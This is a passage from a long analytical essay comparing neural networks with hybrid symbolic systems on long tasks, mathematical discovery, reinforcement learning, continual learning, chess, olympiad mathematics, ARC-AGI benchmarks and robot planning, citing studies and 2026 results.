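If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that voting picks the right one is:

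1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Here k is the number of votes by which an answer must lead to win. At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, voting would choose wrongly about once in a billion moves. The table shows the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Accuracy of one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | Almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

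Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 100 in the first row and 1,000 in the second. The necessary lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. LeCun's formula still holds for the whole chain, but e is now so small that an error remains unlikely even over a million steps.

GPT-4.1 mini made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting helped because the model's mistakes were mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues tested it twice on the same 10,000 positions, it never got the same one wrong both times. Discarding suspicious answers also helped, because the model was wrong about 10% of the time when it wrote more than 700 tokens and about 0.1% of the time when it wrote fewer.

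This result refutes the claim that errors in language models must ruin every long task. It shows less about what a network can do alone, because people supplied the strategy, defined the steps and wrote the code that counted the votes. A program controls the system and calls the network. But the model computed every move and the code contains none of the puzzle's rules, so the bitter lesson is hardly an argument against the system. The same method could work on other tasks that someone can divide into small enough steps, though Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find the right division by itself.

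### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Requiring a larger lead then makes the result worse. Voting picks the right answer 23% of the time if an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and only 2% of the time if it needs a lead of ten.

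*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. Two groups of n pieces face each other in a row with one gap between them, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The study tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without tools and with the strategy in the prompt.

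The models made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. With single steps and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces on each side in 96% of its attempts, but it never solved the puzzle with 15, which should be easier under the compounding formula because it is shorter. The difficult moves also differed between models, so the difficulty seems to come from how each model learned rather than from the puzzle itself.

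Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model look ahead. Whenever its answers to the same step disagree, their program has the model continue for eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before it. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. The program then takes a vote among these longer answers. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the task with 15 pieces in every attempt and with 17 pieces, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts. The older o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces rose from 16% to 56%.

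Splitting a task into the smallest steps is therefore not always best. It keeps earlier mistakes from confusing the model, but it also removes the context the model needs to notice new mistakes. The reasoning models of early 2025 failed at this puzzle with only four pieces on each side, although they had to produce the whole solution at once. GPT-5.2 also used a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have since replaced it, so its failures don't show the limit of what networks can do in late 2026.

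### Built in, learned or left to a tool

Marcus wants a symbolic component to do the planning, because a program that applies the rules of the Tower of Hanoi tracks the position of every disc exactly. He is clearly right about that puzzle. The algorithm fits in a few lines, runs in an instant and makes no mistakes, while Meyerson and colleagues needed over three million calls to a language model to get the same answer. Marcus also cites a robot that solved a small version of the puzzle with a symbolic planner as support for his view. But someone has to know the rules and write them down before a planner can use them.

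Believers in scaling expect training to reduce the error rate and teach models to check their work. METR's time horizons support this view. If every minute of a task carries the same chance of a fatal mistake, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes implies a chance of about 18% per minute, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more implies 0.07% or less. On this simple model, the rate fell by a factor of roughly 250 or more in three years. Better harnesses account for part of that drop, so it doesn't measure how accurately the networks reason by themselves. Pushkin and Abbé also cite a 2023 study in which larger models got better at recalling separate facts, but the gap between knowing two facts and combining them did not shrink.

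A network can also write a program instead of working through every step itself. Listing the 32,767 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs would take about 330,000 tokens, while the models in Lawsen's test needed fewer than 5,000 to write a function that generates them. If each token is right 99.99% of the time, a 5,000-token function has a 61% chance of containing no errors, while the full list has almost no chance. The model can also test the function on three discs first and fix it if it fails.

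Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, and suspect that the models had seen programs for these puzzles in training. That is a good reason to ban tools from an exam, but it matters less for superintelligence, which people define by what a system can accomplish. They also doubt that a model that can't follow simple steps could write complex code. Lawsen's test counts against this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote a correct program for 15 discs even though it failed to list the moves for far smaller towers.

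Tools and symbolic planners both need a problem that a person or the model can state precisely. Many steps in a scientific project or a business plan are judgements that a code interpreter can't make, such as whether a surprising measurement is worth pursuing. Voting helps with these only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and looking ahead helps only if the consequences of a bad choice appear soon. For such work, a hybrid has to rely on the same learned judgement as a network alone.

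## Whether networks can go beyond their training data and keep learning

Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation can take a system far beyond human level, because a language model first learns its judgement from human writing. A network with the lowest possible loss would give every next token the same probability it has in human text, so if people answered a question correctly 40% of the time, the network would too.

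However, developers can make a network choose its most likely output every time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers trained on human chess games. A network that had seen only players rated 1000 or lower played at a rating of about 1500, enough to score roughly 95% against a player rated 1000. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time, and no single mistake is played more than 15% of the time. A network that picks the most common move will then always play the best one, while a faithful imitator would play it only 40% of the time.

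This filters out random mistakes but not mistakes that most people share, and it can't supply a move that nobody would consider. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. A network that imitates people can therefore outperform a typical human, but going beyond what any human knows is harder.

### New mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly models have reached expert level in mathematics. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. The people who set the problems also knew the answers, so solving them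 all would not count as a discovery.

Unsolved problems are a better test. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an unreleased model's proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, and a researcher there said the company "didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved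 the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, people have not yet verified the proof as confidently as a later one about prime numbers.

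There is also a dispute about what the model had seen in training. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. At first, OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders cannot check this, but the results the pair released at the time concerned different equations, so their drafts probably did not contain a finished proof for the model to copy.

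OpenAI's proof uses an outside force that stirs the fluid, which the prize rules allow. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also used AI, claimed a breakdown without such a force. Hindustan Times reports that they had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Counts of the results range from 377 in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) to 706 in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The most important result is a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one of them, Alexander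 Dunn, described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Six weeks later, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human yet fully understood the argument and that the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

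Alpöge chose the approach and steered the project towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor told the press that Masullo's proof takes a completely different approach (Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*), so Claude is unlikely to have copied it.

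Few people expected this so soon. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, although it had made progress on a related problem. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

The Riemann proof shows that a network trained on human text can find something people don't already know. It does not refute Silver and Sutton, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, as they recommend. It also does not show that networks can invent new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The October proof made a new connection, but Alpöge's proof is too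 long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains a new type of mathematics. Even if networks could only make connections, they could still achieve a great deal, since much human research does the same.

### Discovery outside mathematics

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are consistent with this. They include a Lean proof of a conjecture about quantum computing and the discovery by AI of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In both cases a computer can test the result.

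The evidence from the natural sciences is weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, at least part of the discovery was in the model's input.

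AI research is the field that matters most for superintelligence, because believers in scaling expect AI systems to take it over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the agents failed at deciding what was worth trying and whether the results supported a conclusion, which no test suite can check.

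### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning might create new abilities, or it might only make a model use the ones it already has more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning changes a model like this:

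| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the original model does better with 100, because it occasionally solves problem B and the trained model never does. Training has shifted the model toward the approach that usually earned a reward and away from a rarer one that it sometimes needed.

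Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original ones caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The researchers concluded that current training mostly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

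Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, though. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some solutions and found valid reasoning, so guessing cannot explain the whole result. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model they studied stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts.

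Other experiments did find new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. It solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak. On some mathematics problems where the original model was already strong, training reduced the variety of answers and barely improved pass@k.

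In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, so that they could control what it knew at the start. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two operations in a row. The model became better at longer combinations that it had never practised. Training on worked examples of the same combinations, without reinforcement learning, did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning had given the model a new ability to combine operations it already knew.

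These results are compatible, because short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer training on varied problems can add skills. AlphaZero started from random weights and had no existing abilities to make more reliable, so reinforcement learning must be able to create new ones. On long tasks, greater reliability also amounts to a new ability because errors compound. A model that gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time will complete all ten once in ten billion attempts on average, so nobody would see it succeed until training improved the individual steps.

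### Learning after release

A language model's weights normally stop changing when the developer releases it. Developers could keep training it, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show why. Say it multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A simple network multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and both its weights are 1. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Its current answer is 1, so gradient descent raises w₁. It doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0 and w₂ has no effect on the answer. Training ends with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

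The network could have stored both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer each time. But nothing in the new example pushed w₂ towards −1. Mixing the old example into the new training would have done so. Developers use this method, called replay, on a large scale, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Most products avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. There are three main ways for a system to retain something new:

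| Method | Where the new information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in context | Text that the harness includes in every call | The space is limited, and the network has to reinterpret the notes each time |
| Retrieval | A searchable store outside the network | It helps only if the search finds the right entry |
| Weight updates | The network itself | They may damage earlier skills |

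Notes work well for facts, such as the month a company's financial year begins, but badly for skills that are hard to put into words. Someone who has spent five years in a laboratory could not put everything they had learned into a document, however long. Larger contexts and better searches help, but the network that reads the notes is no more skilled than it was when it was released.

In 2026, Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like design, argued that a network cannot acquire continual learning by imitation. For example, suppose a language model studied games from every stage of AlphaZero's training and learned to imitate each stage perfectly. The games would contain the results of AlphaZero's learning but not the procedure that produced them. To keep improving beyond the last stage, the model would have to work out what millions of further weight updates would do,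 while its own weights stayed fixed.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much this proves. One called it a narrow point, because language models have been learning from rewards as well as imitation for some time. A defender of Byrnes answered that rewards cannot turn an imitator into a continual learner, which has to be trained that way from the start. Another reader thought the real obstacle was the architecture. This reader quoted Byrnes as saying that his argument does not cover whether developers could turn post-training into a true continual learning algorithm, although he believes they cannot. That leaves a large gap in the argument, because even if a frozen network cannot imitate the process of learning, its developers can unfreeze it and keep running gradient descent.

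Another reply was that companies have had little reason to add continual learning. They release a new model every few months, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each release. This explains why products lack continual learning, but it doesn't show whether continual learning would work. How quickly a model learns also matters. One reader pointed out that an employee who needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task, instead of the usual five to ten, would be a poor one.

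Another argument for Byrnes's view is that today's narrow superintelligences are all continual learners. AlphaZero kept learning throughout its training, but its weights were fixed when it beat Stockfish. A language model also keeps learning during reinforcement learning and stops at release. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent superhuman skill in a field that developers can simulate beforehand. They matter much more in work that can be learned only by doing it.

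Several recent methods update a network's weights while causing it to forget less. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a network a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Training on new facts changes only the slots that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the network's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training on the same facts.

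Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training data. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications, and trained on those notes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions without seeing the passage. The model reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But it still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

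Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used information in a model's context to guide updates to its weights. One copy of the model sees a demonstration of the task and acts as teacher, while another copy attempts the task without the demonstration and learns to match the teacher. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, which ordinary training on the demonstrations did not achieve.

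These experiments show that neural networks can learn new things without a symbolic component and still keep most of what they knew. But the experiments covered a few tasks or a limited set of facts, not years of work in a changing job. Nobody has shown that the methods remain stable over thousands of updates in a leading model.

### How much text a child needs

People also seem to learn from far less data than networks do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on that amount of text or less. That is around 130 million tokens, while a model trained on 30 trillion tokens is trained on about 230,000 times as much. Critics of scaling take this as evidence that the way networks learn is fundamentally inefficient, which would be a serious handicap in subjects where data are scarce.

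The comparison overstates the child's advantage in some ways. Children also see, touch and try things out, they can ask when they do not understand, and evolution gave their brains a head start. The two also learn different things. Much of the model's extra text goes towards knowledge that no 13-year-old has, such as how to write working code in a dozen programming languages or summarise the tax law of several countries.

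The BabyLM results suggest that networks can learn grammar, at least, without trillions of words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the winning networks, trained on up to 100 million words, did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions. The winners did not become capable assistants, however.

It may be fairer to compare a trained model with an educated adult, since both bring earlier learning to a new task. A language model can often pick up an invented rule from a few examples in its context, about as quickly as a person. It compares less well on tasks that take weeks to learn, because it doesn't gain lasting skill from practice as an adult does. Better methods for updating weights would narrow that gap only if they also needed few examples, because a robot or a laboratory agent can't collect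 230,000 times as much experience as a person would need.

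## Networks alone and hybrids on the same tasks

The clearest way to compare hybrids with networks alone is to give both the same task. Researchers have done this with chess, olympiad mathematics, the ARC-AGI puzzles and robot planning. The systems always differed in data, computing time or human help, so differences in their scores may not be due to design alone.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a transformer can play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained transformers with up to 270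 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the transformer once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish's rating on the same site was 2940, so the two look almost equal. But Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, and against programs the transformer reached only 2299. A player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's can expect this share of the points:

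share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a rating gap of 641 points, Stockfish would be expected to score about 98% of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost games, while programs play on and punish occasional tactical mistakes. The ratings of people and programs may also not be comparable.

The team also ran a tournament between programs:

| System | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
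|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, give the fairest comparison because each played with and without search. Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. It also used more computation, running 400 simulations, while the network alone had about 30 legal moves to evaluate in a typical position.

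The comparison between the transformer and Stockfish is much less equal. The transformer learned everything from Stockfish's estimates, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than its source. Stockfish also helped during play. The transformer sometimes switched between winning plans in clearly won positions, so when its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program called Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

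A better network design can narrow the gap. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) let their transformer learn a separate relation for each pair of squares, because the squares that matter most to a bishop may be far away along a diagonal. The transformer reached a rating of 2347 without search, using about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' largest model. It also recognised some positions that search misjudged. In one drawn game, Leela set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its own position as one that normally wins more than 99% of the time, while Monroe and Chalmers' network estimated a 76% chance of a draw.

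This network's training games came from an earlier network that used search, so it also learned from a hybrid. Hybrids still led in 2025, when *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* named Stockfish 17, which combines search with a small network, as the strongest chess program.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year, worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them and reached the standard for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

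A year later, language models did better under conditions much closer to those of the contestants. An advanced DeepMind model read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and finished within the time limit. The Independent quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that the model scored 35 out of 42 and saying that the graders found most of its solutions easy to follow. OpenAI also claimed a gold-level result. According to the commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI tested its model under exam conditions without tools or internet access. But Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the competition, so the IMO certified only Google's score.

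The format and marking scale were the same in both years, but the problems were different, so a small difference in score would mean little. The change in working conditions is more significant, since the 2025 models needed neither a human translator nor Lean while they worked. A time limit does not limit computing power, though, because many copies of a model can work in parallel. Developers may also have used proof checkers in training. AlphaProof's method still has the advantage that Lean guarantees a finished proof is valid, while an ordinary proof needs a competent reader to check it.

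In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu says the IMO's organisers graded the AI solutions and the rules banned human help. These claims come from the companies, although a Romanian report, Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), also describes the grading as official. The investor Deedy Das separately reported full marks for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. That evidence is weaker because Das ran the test himself and, according to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Claude graded the answers.

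Formal proof became useful again on harder problems. For example, after OpenAI's agents wrote their proof of the Navier–Stokes result, another model translated it into Lean. The network had taken over the search for a proof, but people still wanted a symbolic program to verify it.

### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is correct. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising earlier answers should help little.

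At first, program search did best on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. By July 2026, ARC Prize had reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

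ARC-AGI-2 made the rules harder to combine, and the released version of o3 scored only 6.5%. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, built a hybrid for it at a company called CoreThink AI:

1. Ordinary code divides each grid into objects and records their colours, sizes and positions.
2. A language model suggests which of 22 basic patterns could explain the change.
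3. The program keeps suggestions that recur across the examples and pass its checks.
4. Another call to a language model uses these suggestions as a hint and writes several answers, and the program takes a vote on each cell.

With the same underlying model, the system scored 15.0% without hints or voting, 17.5% with voting, 20.5% with hints and 24.4% with both. The hints helped more than the voting, although preparing them took extra calls to a language model. GPT-5 Pro scored 18.3% by itself. But a rival program without the symbolic description of objects reached 26.6%. It had a language model write rules in English, test them on the examples and revise them. Choosing between the two systems' answers raised the score to 30.8%, the best under these test conditions in November 2025. In December, ARC Prize reported a higher score of 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, though on a different set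 of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on the number of actions relative to a human baseline, so a model loses points if it takes more actions to win. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

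### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI had already found the likely cause of the gap while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. A model could work out that a certain button turns a bridge, press it, and then have to work that out again.

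OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different settings of how long the model reasons:

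| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The weights and the games were the same, so the difference comes from the model's access to its earlier reasoning. With that access, Astra did better without extra thinking than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less, because it did not have to keep working out the rules again.

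OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also treats every company's models alike. It now publishes both scores. OpenAI has the better argument about what Astra can do, since discarding a player's reasoning after every move is an odd way to test learning. But the Standard score is the right one for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

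Neither harness contains a planner or any rules of the games, so the gap between them is not evidence for symbolic reasoning. Astra supplied its own symbols, recording plans in its notes in an invented shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote its own search algorithms and planners. For one maze game, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. This looks a lot like the combination of intuition and program search that Chollet recommended, except that the network wrote the search itself.

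Running at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most problems outside the games lack.

### A robot and a tower of blocks

The best recent result for hybrids comes from robotics. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared two kinds of system on a simulated robot arm solving a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs.

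The comparison tested a hybrid system against π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The team trained one copy of π0 to play the whole game from the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". They trained another to follow single commands, such as "Pick the blue block", and gave it a perfect plan. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chose the order of moves, then a trained detector located the blocks and small networks carried out the moves.

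| | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block tower | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block tower | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The hybrid used about an eightieth as much training energy as π0 and still handled a four-block tower, which neither system had trained on. It learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, while π0 trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete games. The hybrid inferred the rules of the puzzle from the demonstrations, so nobody had to write them into the planner. But people labelled the steps that connected one arrangement of blocks to the next. They also designed the system for tasks of this kind, as Marcus, who welcomes the study, notes.

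The results are weaker evidence about planning than the headline figures suggest. A three-block tower takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven will succeed in 38% of attempts (0.87⁷), close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The same calculation predicts 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. Poor execution could therefore explain most of the difference on three blocks. Duggan and colleagues attribute π0's failures mainly to this, although many came in the first few steps rather than being spread evenly. The copy given a perfect plan never finished a tower, which confirms that planning was not the only problem.

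With four blocks, π0 seemed to repeat what it had memorised. Both copies tried to put the first block where it belongs in the three-block game, even though one had received the correct instruction. This is a failure to generalise, but the result covers only one open model from 2024. When the team asked GPT-5 to plan the moves from pictures, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans.

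The energy figures cover only π0's extra training for this task. Including its original training would widen the gap, though that training also serves other tasks. In absolute terms, 68.5 MJ is only 19 kilowatt-hours. Symbolic methods are also not always efficient. Wan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's symbolic part does 19.3% of the arithmetic but takes most of the running time, because its irregular steps make poor use of graphics chips.

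As in the Tufts study, the hybrid did better in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026). A model with four billion weights collected the relevant facts about a simulated household and passed them to a symbolic planner. This hybrid completed 94.5% of tasks on one benchmark and 90.3% on another, while a model with 27 billion weights that chose its actions directly completed 62.5% and 26.9%. Again the two systems had different information, because the planner had an explicit account of what each action does, which the larger model had to infer.

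### Whether networks catch up

These cases suggest that hybrids do well first and general networks overtake them later, though this pattern fits some tasks much better than others.

| Task | Early leader | What happened next | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Hybrids, 2024 | Language models did better in 2025 | Good |
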